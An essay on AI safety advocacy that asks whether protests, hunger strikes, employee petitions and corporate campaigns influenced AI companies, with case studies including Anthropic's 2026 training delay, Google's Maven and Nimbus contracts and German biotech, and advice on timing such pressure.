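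These two campaigns were trying to change the law, so it would be unfair to judge them by whether a company changed a release. But the walkout shows that the order of events can be misleading. Amodei had already argued before the walkout, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September, that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The organisers quoted this on their own page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, along with warnings from Altman and from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The campaigners were using the company's words well before Anthropic announced any delay, so it would be wrong to treat everything the company did afterwards as a response to them.

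Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November gave protesters a fixed public date, much like an annual general meeting. More than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters, and police arrested about four (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). The protesters were mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Raemon, who took part, wrote in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (2026) that they mainly wanted the government to ban it or the companies to stop voluntarily. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

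On 23 November Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that his demands included an end to recursive self-improvement and that Anthropic spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He said he would stop if any one of his eight conditions were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). This was a sensible way to make a concession easier, since the company could choose the least demanding condition.

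### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November, a week after Callender stopped eating, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

Amodei gave two main reasons for the delay. Anthropic wanted to better secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. It also wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself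 to a higher standard.

He announced other changes too. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models while its safeguards caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN).

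The training delay and the release pause are easy to confuse. Anthropic had not begun the main training of the delayed model, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Nolan both put the delay in their headlines as if the company were holding back a nearly finished model. For a campaigner, the period before the main training is a much earlier stage, when a delay still costs the company relatively little.

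### Did the protesters cause the delay?

Anthropic has said only that it made the decision recently. If the delay is exactly six weeks and training starts in January, the run had been due to begin on 20 November or later. The decision could therefore have come just after the protest on 19 November, or weeks before it. The staff transfers had begun months earlier, so Anthropic was probably moving in this direction before its shares were on sale and before Callender's hunger strike.

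Amodei's public reasons concern AI itself. He wrote in September that it had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. Ortutay reports that in early November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers, who had seen internal data and interviewed staff, thought that help from AI accounted for much of the increase. A chief executive who believed this would have a reason to slow down even without protests.

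In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies added to the pressure by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Its wording is much closer to Amodei's than the protesters' wording is. He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

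Nolan presents Amodei's proposed waiting period as a way to address some of his critics' concerns about recursive self-improvement. This is the closest match between what critics wanted and what Anthropic did, but the reporter made that connection, not Amodei. Protesters wanted a ban, and the two-week wait Anthropic adopted is closer to what policy researchers had proposed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already written about such waits, calling them "deployment lags". If outsiders influenced this part of the plan, the researchers are at least as likely to have done so as the protesters.

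Callender was still on hunger strike on 2 December, his tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), so he evidently didn't think Anthropic had met any of his eight conditions.

The protests may still have influenced the decision by making executives worry about the company's reputation, or by making a delay easier to defend to colleagues. But the announcement would make sense without them, and there is no account from inside the company of the protests playing a role.

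Some people doubt that the delay was much of a concession. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power to refine them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that the company was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from improving its models to making them safer. Outsiders can't easily settle this, but the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to work with might be able to. They are independent experts with roughly the same access as employees.

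Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, whereas Hendricks and Singhal found that shares fell on average when promised products were late. Anthropic hadn't publicly promised this model by a particular date, which may explain part of the difference. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Even so, other executives may now find it harder to argue that investors would never tolerate a delay.

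### How much time does it buy?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect it to delay dangerous AI capabilities by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the median delay in their model is two to three days, which they think is slightly too low.

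Six weeks is 42 days, so on this estimate only about 5–7% of the delay carries through, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments and improving their methods with existing models, then use what they learn when the large run begins.

The same group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic applied it to every new model while AI progress accelerated, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two results look consistent, but any error in the forecasting model would affect both. Both also assume that Anthropic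 continues the wait for years, or at least for as long as the acceleration lasts, although it has so far called the wait an experiment.

Critics who want AI development to stop consider these numbers trivial. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Amodei himself had suggested in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

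However, the forecasters estimated how much later dangerous abilities would arrive, while Anthropic said it mainly wanted time to protect the weights and improve alignment. If better security prevented the theft of one model, the delay could be valuable even if dangerous abilities arrived no later. Campaigners who wanted safer training might reasonably count that as progress, though it would do almost nothing for those who wanted a slower race.

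### Attention, promises, procedure and release

The table lists what followed each campaign, and says where there is evidence that the campaign helped to bring it about.

| Campaign | Attention | Promises | Changed procedure | Changed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Worldwide and lasting | No pause promised | None known | None known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Press coverage and 60 parliamentarians | None of the three requests accepted | Earlier UK access to Gemini 3 Pro, perhaps partly because of the letter | None known |
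| GPT-4o users, 2025 | Wide coverage within a day | Notice before any retirement | None known | Model restored because of complaints, then retired six months later |
| Hunger strikes, 2025 | Press coverage | None from either company | None known | None known |
| Protests and petitions, 2026 | Repeated coverage, with rallies in 50 US cities and campuses | Anthropic may extend its delay; no known link | Anthropic's 14-day wait and staff transfers; no known link | Anthropic's training delay and release pause; no known link |

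## Does outside pressure help those who argue for caution inside?

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the protests of November 2026 came up when its executives discussed delaying their next model. In a few other cases, researchers have interviewed people who took part in such discussions, or staff have described them afterwards. Their accounts suggest that outside pressure reaches these discussions. But it helps anyone who already had a reason to oppose the project, including some people who don't care about safety at all. It can also give managers a reason to stop listening to critics inside the company.

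### German drug companies and genetic engineering

In the early 1980s German drug companies were among the first to explore genetic engineering, but a decade later some of the largest had fallen behind. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, asked whether protests had contributed to this. They studied six companies between 1980 and 1990: Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim. They collected 295 newspaper articles along with company and activist documents, and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists. They stopped at 1990 because a federal law on genetic engineering took effect the following year, and they wanted to study the effect of the protests without it.

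The activists had almost no formal power over these companies. They started no consumer boycott, the main shareholders rejected their resolutions, and labour leaders saw them as a threat to jobs. Executives dismissed their arguments in private as well as in public. Even so, several companies moved investment away from biotechnology in Germany.

Weber and colleagues explain this through disagreements among managers. A large biotechnology project needed a senior champion and support from colleagues in other divisions. The protests made that champion's role less attractive. A former head of research recalled that some scientists didn't tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise them. The protests also gave arguments to people who opposed the projects for other reasons. Chemists whose skills were losing value could cite the public's safety concerns, and so could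 the heads of chemical divisions competing for the same money.

The activists also made the investments riskier. They filed objections to new plants and sued over procedure, and in the state of Hesse a Green environment minister blocked Hoechst's permits for a time. Approval took a few months for a Boehringer Mannheim plant in Bavaria and at least four years for Hoechst in Frankfurt. By one executive's rule of thumb, a year's delay cut a drug's total return by 30%, three times as much as overspending the development budget by half. Because of this risk, a manager who thought the activists were entirely wrong could still prefer to build a chemical plant.

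Hoechst's board decided in 1988 to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany. Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California, and BASF put its main research centre near Boston. The two Boehringer companies, which specialised in drugs, continued their work in Germany and brought more biotechnology products to market in the 1990s. "It was not about caving in or winning," Weber says in Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011).

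With only six companies, it is hard to say which difference mattered. The Boehringer companies were specialised, but they also operated in conservative areas with few activists. Schering is more informative because it was in Berlin, a centre of the protests. It mostly held back in the late 1980s, then got new management, began selling its chemical businesses and bought two American biotechnology companies in 1990. The protests hadn't stopped, so the managers' view of their business must have mattered too. The interviewees were also recalling decisions from the 1980s, and an executive whose company fell behind might prefer to blame protesters.

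If the explanation is right, a company that only builds AI models should be harder to influence than a large company that builds them as a sideline, because its managers have nowhere else to invest the money. Campaigners should also consider that much of the contested work moved to other countries and continued there.

### How outside pressure can help or hurt critics

Journalists and campaigners can sometimes give employees evidence about their own company, because employees may know less about it than outsiders assume. Outsiders can also increase the risk to the company's reputation, which an employee can point out without having to win the ethical argument. And they can make it harder for the company to recruit and keep staff. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) argues that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power because demand for them far exceeded supply. It quotes DeepMind's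 Demis Hassabis advising researchers to "vote with their feet". A manager who expects ten people to leave can weigh their departure alongside the project's other drawbacks.

But people inside a company under attack may unite to defend it. In Germany the public relations departments organised a counter-campaign, and some of the scientists ended up defending the technology in school halls. Managers may also worry about leaks and restrict what staff can discuss.

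Outside scrutiny can also make an internal critic look disloyal. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Sam Altman had reprimanded Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, over a paper she had co-written that compared the company's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman told colleagues that the paper was damaging because a federal agency was investigating OpenAI. Without the investigation, Toner might have published the same criticism without much trouble.

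### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

Google's staff have campaigned against two large government contracts, with opposite results. The first was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google won its part of the work in September 2017 and tried to keep its role quiet by working through another contractor. The Intercept (2018) and Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018. Within weeks, thousands of employees had signed a letter asking Google to cancel it. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter, and about a dozen employees resigned.

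On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The campaign had succeeded in three months, with nine months left on the contract. Pi and colleagues write that employee protests "halted" Google's Maven contracts, which is slightly too strong, since Google kept working on the project until the contract ended. Google also didn't promise to refuse other military work.

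Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. Three months before Google signed, its own consultants suggested that it bar Israel's military from buying or using its AI tools, according to Deccan Herald. The contract was public by May 2021. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said the tender was written so that the companies could not shut down services, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Israel government says AWS and Google can't boycott Nimbus project*.

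The workers published their letter that October, about five months later. More than 90 Google employees and 300 at Amazon signed it, all anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Computer Weekly's *Google workers oppose cloud contract with Israeli government*. Google dismissed 28 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins at two of its offices, and the campaign later put the total at about 50. The contract was still in force in October 2026.

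| | Project Maven | Project Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | US Department of Defense | Israeli government, including the military |
| Value | $9 million at first; Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon |
| When the contract became public | Six months after Google won it, with a year left to run | Around the time the companies won it |
| Staff letter | Over 4,000 names | Over 90 Google and 300 Amazon workers, unnamed |
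| Way out | Let the contract expire in March 2019 | None known without breaking the terms |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google kept the contract |

The renewal date clearly helped the Maven campaign. Google could give its staff what they wanted without breaking a promise to its customer, whereas leaving Nimbus would have meant a dispute with a government. *Correcting the Record*, a statement by No Tech for Apartheid, which campaigns against Nimbus, cites leaked documents that describe the contract as "non negotiable" and let Israel change it unilaterally. The group has an interest in showing how much Google gave away, but the lawyer's 2021 account supports the same conclusion.

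But the contract terms can't explain the whole difference. Over forty times as many Google employees signed the Maven letter as the Nimbus letter, and the initial Maven contract was tiny. A company can also sometimes restrict a customer if it wants to. Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its services in 2025, though under a different contract. Google might have kept Nimbus even if it had been free to leave.

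The Maven case includes a rare example of an executive explaining a decision to her own staff. Greene said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to three people at the meeting cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). She had little reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence in front of them, since that would encourage more protests.

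### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

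OpenAI and Google both accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, but OpenAI faced more public pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that OpenAI's deal led to dissent among its staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google signed in late April with much less public attention. Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May, but managers told staff that Google "proudly" worked with the military.

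A lawyer at the research group LawAI thought that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. Google's contract says that the company's technology "should not be used for" such surveillance, but experts found nothing in it that would force the Pentagon to comply. The contract also requires Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

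This is one of the better comparisons because the two deals had the same customer and were only weeks apart. It suggests public anger strengthened the people at OpenAI who wanted tighter terms. But OpenAI was easier to accuse of hypocrisy because it had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before signing, and it depends heavily on ChatGPT subscribers. The lawyer also warned that other, unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee.

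Outside pressure can just as easily help the people who want to go ahead. The Pentagon was also pressing these companies, and after it punished Anthropic, Google's managers could argue that refusing the same terms would be legally and commercially dangerous. An employee arguing for caution in April had to answer that argument, which hadn't existed in January.

### What employees have said

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, began trying to influence Google's decision about two months before it signed, as he describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). More than 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose such a deal. Turner also wrote a framework of limits for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. At his request, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

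Turner thought Dean could stop the Pentagon deal by threatening to leave. In an article for Transformer, a publication about AI policy, he calls Dean's leverage "enormous". But by his account, Dean never took a firm stand, nobody at Google evaluated the framework, and Google signed the deal quietly. Dean left in August to start a company with colleagues, though Turner notes no public sign that the deal was the reason.

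Turner is especially critical of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. At its conference, members voted almost unanimously by show of hands to support a statement backing Anthropic, but the promised formal vote never took place. Turner says the association wasted two months in which it could have influenced Google. He clearly believed that outside support would have helped him. It might have helped, although an academic statement seems unlikely to move managers who were prepared to ignore 1,000 of their own employees.

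Turner's account is one person's recollection of a dispute he lost, and he warns that readers can't verify how he characterises other people. It is still useful evidence about timing. He acted before the decision, had a workable proposal and reached a very senior colleague, and the company went ahead anyway.

Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that organising had become harder because, after Maven, the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. If she is right, the success of the 2018 protest made it harder for staff to object in 2026. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly told them. So the smaller number of signatures doesn't prove that fewer people objected.

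Employees' bargaining power may also have declined. Belfield expected the conditions behind it to last, but current and former Google employees say layoffs and spending cuts have weakened it. Some executives may hope that AI will replace engineers. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in the UK sought to unionise, partly to regain bargaining power, according to Fortune (2026).

Others have left. A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, followed in October. She began to question her role when she learned about Nimbus, and stopped working for a time the day after the Pentagon deal became public in April (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC found several more who had left or were leaving (quoted in Slashdot, 2026,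 *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*).

These departures hurt the company. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) lists the fight over defence contracts among the reasons insiders wondered whether Google had lost its way. But none of the departures is known to have changed the contract, and each left one fewer critic inside the company for the next dispute.

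Most of these accounts come from people who lost the argument inside their company. An employee who used a newspaper story to win a two-week delay would have little reason to write about it, and might lose colleagues' trust by doing so. An employee whose position was weakened by an outside protest might also keep quiet. The published testimony therefore probably leaves out many of the most useful cases.

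### Do confrontational groups help moderate ones?

Campaigners have argued for decades about the "radical flank effect", the influence of a movement's most confrontational groups on its moderate ones. Some expect moderates to benefit because they look reasonable by comparison and a company may prefer to deal with them. Others expect people to judge the whole movement by its most extreme members.

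Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, people read about groups campaigning for animal rights or action on climate change. Although the description of the moderate group stayed the same, people supported that group more when another group in the same movement used tactics such as violence or destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

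In six earlier experiments, reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking roads or vandalism, reduced support for the movement that used them. In five of the six, people also became less supportive of the cause itself. These results seem to conflict with the later ones but are compatible, because a moderate group can become more popular while its movement as a whole becomes less so.

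Some evidence also comes from a real campaign. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The change was small, and the survey, unlike an experiment, couldn't rule out other causes.

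These findings may not apply well to AI companies. The participants were members of the public giving opinions, while a chief executive has to decide whether to delay a product and may worry that any concession will reward outside campaigners. Most protests against AI companies have also been peaceful. A march for a total ban makes a radical demand but uses ordinary tactics, so judging by the 2022 experiments, it would do little to help a group that only wants better testing.

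Safety staff are in a different position from the moderate groups in the experiments, which participants could see were separate organisations from the radical ones. A manager who has just walked past a blockade may be less sure that an employee making similar arguments in a meeting is separate from the protesters. No experiment seems to have tested this. The closest evidence is perhaps the campaign against Russell Athletic, where administrators disliked the sit-ins but listened to the factory workers who came later.

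### What can an outsider infer?

Outsiders usually see only the decision and a public explanation written to protect the company's reputation. What executives tell their own staff is more informative, particularly when it is embarrassing, as Greene's remark about the backlash was. It also helps to compare the company with a similar one that faced less pressure. OpenAI's promise to renegotiate would be weaker evidence that pressure had an effect if Google had made the same promise.

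People mostly resign after losing an argument, so a resignation suggests that a company's internal critics were losing. As an illustration, suppose the critics are equally likely to be winning or losing, and that a senior critic resigns 5% of the time when winning and 30% of the time when losing. A resignation then raises the chance that the critics were losing from 50% to about 86%. The Maven resignations were unusual because they came while Google could still decline to renew the contract, so they worked partly as a warning that others might resign.

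Outsiders learn even less from silence. Employees who don't complain may agree with the decision, not know about it, be afraid to speak, or be making progress in private. A campaigner who hears nothing from inside a laboratory can't tell which of these is true, and would be unwise to assume that more pressure will help the people there. Campaigners can sometimes ask them, though employees who answer may be risking their jobs.

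## How should AI safety advocates time their pressure?

Advocates who want to change how a company handles its next model should probably make their request months ahead and tie it to the release rather than to a fixed date. Public protest can wait until reporters are paying attention. Advocates who want a law or an international treaty have no company deadline, so steady organising matters more than any one date. Nobody has tested this advice on AI companies. Most of it comes by analogy from shareholder votes, consumer boycotts and protests against other technologies, and campaigners disagree about how well those comparisons apply.

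### Five goals and their deadlines

A campaigner might want a company to delay a model, let outsiders test it, or publish its model card by release day. Companies decide these things at different times. They rarely reveal when, so the dates below are guesses based on the usual order of work.

| Goal | When to ask | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Before the main training, or at least before the company promises anyone a date | The launch moves, and people involved name the campaign as a reason |
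| Have outsiders test the model | Before staff plan the final tests | The testers confirm when they had access and what they could examine |
| Get a model card on release day | Up to the last week or two, if the tests have taken place | The card comes out with the model and contains the results requested |
| Change a standing policy | While the company is revising it, or after a release that exposed a gap | The company publishes the new rule and follows it at the next release |
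| Build a movement | Any time | Members stay active between protests and recruit others |

A delayed release may achieve less than it seems to. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the researcher Anton Leicht warned that keeping advanced models for internal use can look like a win for safety but be counterproductive. Staff could still use such a model to develop the next one while outsiders learned nothing about it. Campaigners who worry mainly about AI speeding up AI research should therefore ask for limits on internal use, and ask much earlier than they would for a delayed release.

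### Asking in private

Executives agree most easily to a request before they have announced a plan and before agreeing looks like surrender. Private requests suit tests, model cards and modest policy changes. Advocates need to know who can approve the request, and it must be precise enough for both sides to tell whether the company has met it.

A vague request lets a company offer something easier. Tyler Johnston, who had worked for the animal welfare group The Humane League, founded The Midas Project to put similar pressure on AI companies. Its first public campaign asked an AI coding startup to test for dangerous capabilities. The startup published an acceptable use policy instead, according to Manifund's *The Midas Project*, an application for funding. Such a policy restricts how customers use a product but doesn't reveal what the product can do. Johnston thought the campaign hadn't yet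 been strong enough. A company can make the same substitution in a private meeting.

Campaigners may not know yet which tests to ask for. Animal welfare groups had a similar problem when they wanted food companies to switch to slower-growing chickens before anyone knew which breeds were best, so they asked companies to commit to whichever breeds a named certifier later approved. Before an independent body has finished its list of tests, an AI company could likewise promise to run whichever ones the body approves and publish the results. Campaigners could then make their request while the company's plans are still flexible. But this only works if both sides trust the body, and a company could agree and then lobby for easy tests.

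Private talks most often fail because the company is polite and does nothing. Most of the activists Woods interviewed found that serious talks began only after they went public, so a private request should include a deadline for a reply. Success is also hard to prove, because a company that changes its plan can say it always meant to. A group could send a dated copy of its request to a journalist or lawyer at the start, which would at least prove what it asked for and when.

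### Can an AI company afford to give in?

AI policy has research institutes that advise companies and protest groups that want a moratorium. It has fewer organisations whose paid staff press a specific company on one demand for months. Supporters of corporate campaigns want to fill this gap. *Announcing The Midas Project and our first campaign* argues that pressure could create a "race to the top" on safety, as it did on the treatment of chickens.

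A former animal welfare campaigner has objected that concessions carry very different costs in the two industries. A food company can estimate the price of cage-free eggs, which might add 10% or 20% to the cost of one ingredient. An AI developer that falls behind might lose an entire market, so it can't put a limit on the cost of a concession. If so, only an enormous threat would persuade it to adopt serious safeguards.

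A good reply to this objection is that if falling behind is so damaging to a company, then a campaign that distracts senior staff or drives away researchers is more damaging too. The campaigner accepted this and became less sure of the objection.

In Baron and Diermeier's terms, competition raises both the cost of conceding and the harm a group can do, and which effect is larger depends on what the group asks for. Suppose a campaign could do $50 million of harm. A developer would refuse a three-month delay that would lose it $2 billion, but would agree to prepare a fuller model card for $1 million. The objection is therefore serious for campaigns to stop or slow development, but weak for those about tests and disclosure.

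Campaigners can also try to remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 called on chief executives to pause if everyone else did too. Michaël Trazzi had asked Google DeepMind for much the same promise during his hunger strike.

### Protesting on a public date

A small group can get a lot of attention if it protests where reporters already are. In May 2023 a few protesters gathered when OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke at University College London, the day after he met the British prime minister. The BBC, Time and several other outlets covered them. The international news agency AFP reported on a small protest at Anthropic's stock market debut in *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). KQED reported that others protested in New York to coincide with the listing.

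Timing a protest to a date suits groups that need recruits, donors or name recognition, and the date is all they need to know. It goes wrong when they expect the protest to change a decision the company has already made. Trazzi chose a hunger strike partly because a brief protest had frustrated him. "You pressure them by getting some immediate attention, by coming every day," he says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. But a hunger striker's health limits how long the protest can last, so the tactic is badly suited to a decision that may be months away.

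Groups can also get attention without waiting for an event. ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, pays popular YouTube creators to make videos about the risks of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow sponsored by ControlAI got 1.8 million.

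Views and headlines only measure exposure. A better test is how many of the people who first heard of the group that week come to a meeting a month later. If the group also claims influence, it needs separate evidence that the company acted differently.

### Criticising one release to change the next

Campaigners who wait until after a release can compare what the company promised with what it did. They don't have to guess the launch date, and the company will probably release another model within months. PauseAI UK took this approach in its letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Waiting suits procedures that a company repeats, such as outside testing, and it requires a written promise and a record of how the company broke it.

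A watchdog can collect this material at any time. Tyler Johnston explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* that he has applied methods from animal rights work to AI companies, including in an investigation called the OpenAI Files.

If a company releases a model every four months and plans its tests three months ahead, a complaint that takes six weeks to prepare will come too late to affect the next model and can influence only the one after it. The company may also rewrite the promise. The approach makes little sense if a single release could do irreversible harm.

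Campaigners would have good evidence that their criticism worked if the company changed the specific practice they had criticised while similar companies that faced no complaint kept theirs. Google's earlier access for British testers doesn't clearly pass this test.

### Waiting for something to go wrong

The history of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe is the main analogy for saving resources until an incident occurs. Activists had questioned the technology since the 1980s, when most of the public had hardly heard of it. The first GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, just as mad cow disease became a scandal, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made headlines in February 1997. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

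Campaigners then pressured supermarkets. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large European chains followed by the spring of 1999. That June, several governments refused to approve any new GM crops, and the resulting moratorium lasted until 2002.

It helped the campaigners against GM food that they already had organisations and a demand when the public became anxious. Kingdon would have called this a policy window. It opened even though none of the events of 1996 and 1997 had shown that GM food was harmful, and mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering.

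Campaigners against GM food had advantages that AI campaigners mostly lack. Green parties sat in several governments, and individual countries could block GM crops without waiting for a treaty. Supermarkets gave up little by dropping GM food, because shoppers saw few benefits from it. By contrast, many people use AI every day and would notice a restriction.

Estimates of how much the protests mattered are also very rough. One estimate is that they changed the chance of a moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, but it comes from a quick survey of famous cases in which governments or companies restrained a technology. Starting from such cases tends to overrate protest, because the moratorium might well have happened anyway and the survey leaves out many failed protests. The same survey estimates that opponents had a 30 to 60 point effect on the cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment.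 That case is closer to a fight over an unreleased model because the opponents acted before anyone had used the technology, although no company was counting on the experiment for billions in revenue.

Most plant scientists think Europe restricted GM crops far too much. An incident can help campaigners win a bad rule as easily as a good one, particularly if the incident has little to do with the danger they are worried about.

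PauseAI UK has plans for what AI safety advocates call a "warning shot", an accident or attack that reveals how dangerous AI could become. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) imagines volunteers contacting every major British newspaper and protesting daily wherever the prime minister goes. In his most hopeful version, a million people march in Westminster. A commenter estimated the chance of this version at about 0.5% by multiplying a 50% chance that protests keep growing quickly, a 10% chance of a big enough warning shot and a 10% chance that the government responds. These numbers are guesses, but breaking the plan down this way usefully separates what PauseAI can influence from what it can't.

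Waiting for an incident also costs money. If there is a 5% chance each month of a suitable one, a group with funds for five months has a 23% chance of still being open when it happens. With funds for two years, the chance is 71%. The group needs to have a finished proposal and a list of people to call before the incident. It also needs to decide beforehand what kind of incident would count, or its members may spend the first week arguing about whether to act. The best sign of success would be an official response that includes details only the group had proposed.

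### Organising when nothing is happening

PauseAI's leaders think a movement has to exist before the opportunity comes. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. They conclude that better briefings won't persuade politicians who see no votes in the issue. They favour local groups whose members train new organisers, so that PauseAI can grow quickly when an event creates an opportunity. They say PauseAI has built a presence in more than 15 countries since 2023 for about $600,000.

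A campaign for a treaty to pause the most advanced AI has no release date to work back from. Some people want the pause to begin just before AI becomes superhuman, when researchers could study the most relevant systems. Those who favor campaigning earlier reply that nobody knows when AI will reach that point or how long it would take to win a pause. They are right that a campaign can't be timed that precisely, but this doesn't settle when the pause itself should start.

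Leicht, the best-known critic of this strategy, argues that a movement needs a simple demand and keeps it for years, while useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement organised around a pause at GPT-4's level would have an unworkable demand today. Members also can't see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so they may drift towards causes with more visible results. If politicians discover that donors created a movement, they may stop believing in the public concern that existed without it.

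Da Rui and Fournes accept several of these dangers. They want a single demand because they think people can't rally behind a list of policy options. To prevent drift, they rely on a charter and a brand that local groups can lose the right to use. Leicht prefers narrow groups that each represent a particular set of people, and names Encode, which began as a youth organisation, as a model. Qureshi interviewed Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, in May 2026 and credits the group with major victories, including AI safety laws in California and New York. This is some evidence for Leicht's approach, although other groups also worked on those laws.

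It is also unclear how fast a movement focused on extreme risks can grow. Miller estimates that PauseAI UK's protests have roughly doubled in size every seven months, up to about 300 people in London in February 2026. The same commenter pointed out that about half of those 300 came through Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's present harms. By the commenter's count, PauseAI's own turnout grew from about 20 people to 150 in two and a half years, which is a doubling about every ten months, and nearly all of the increase came at the end.

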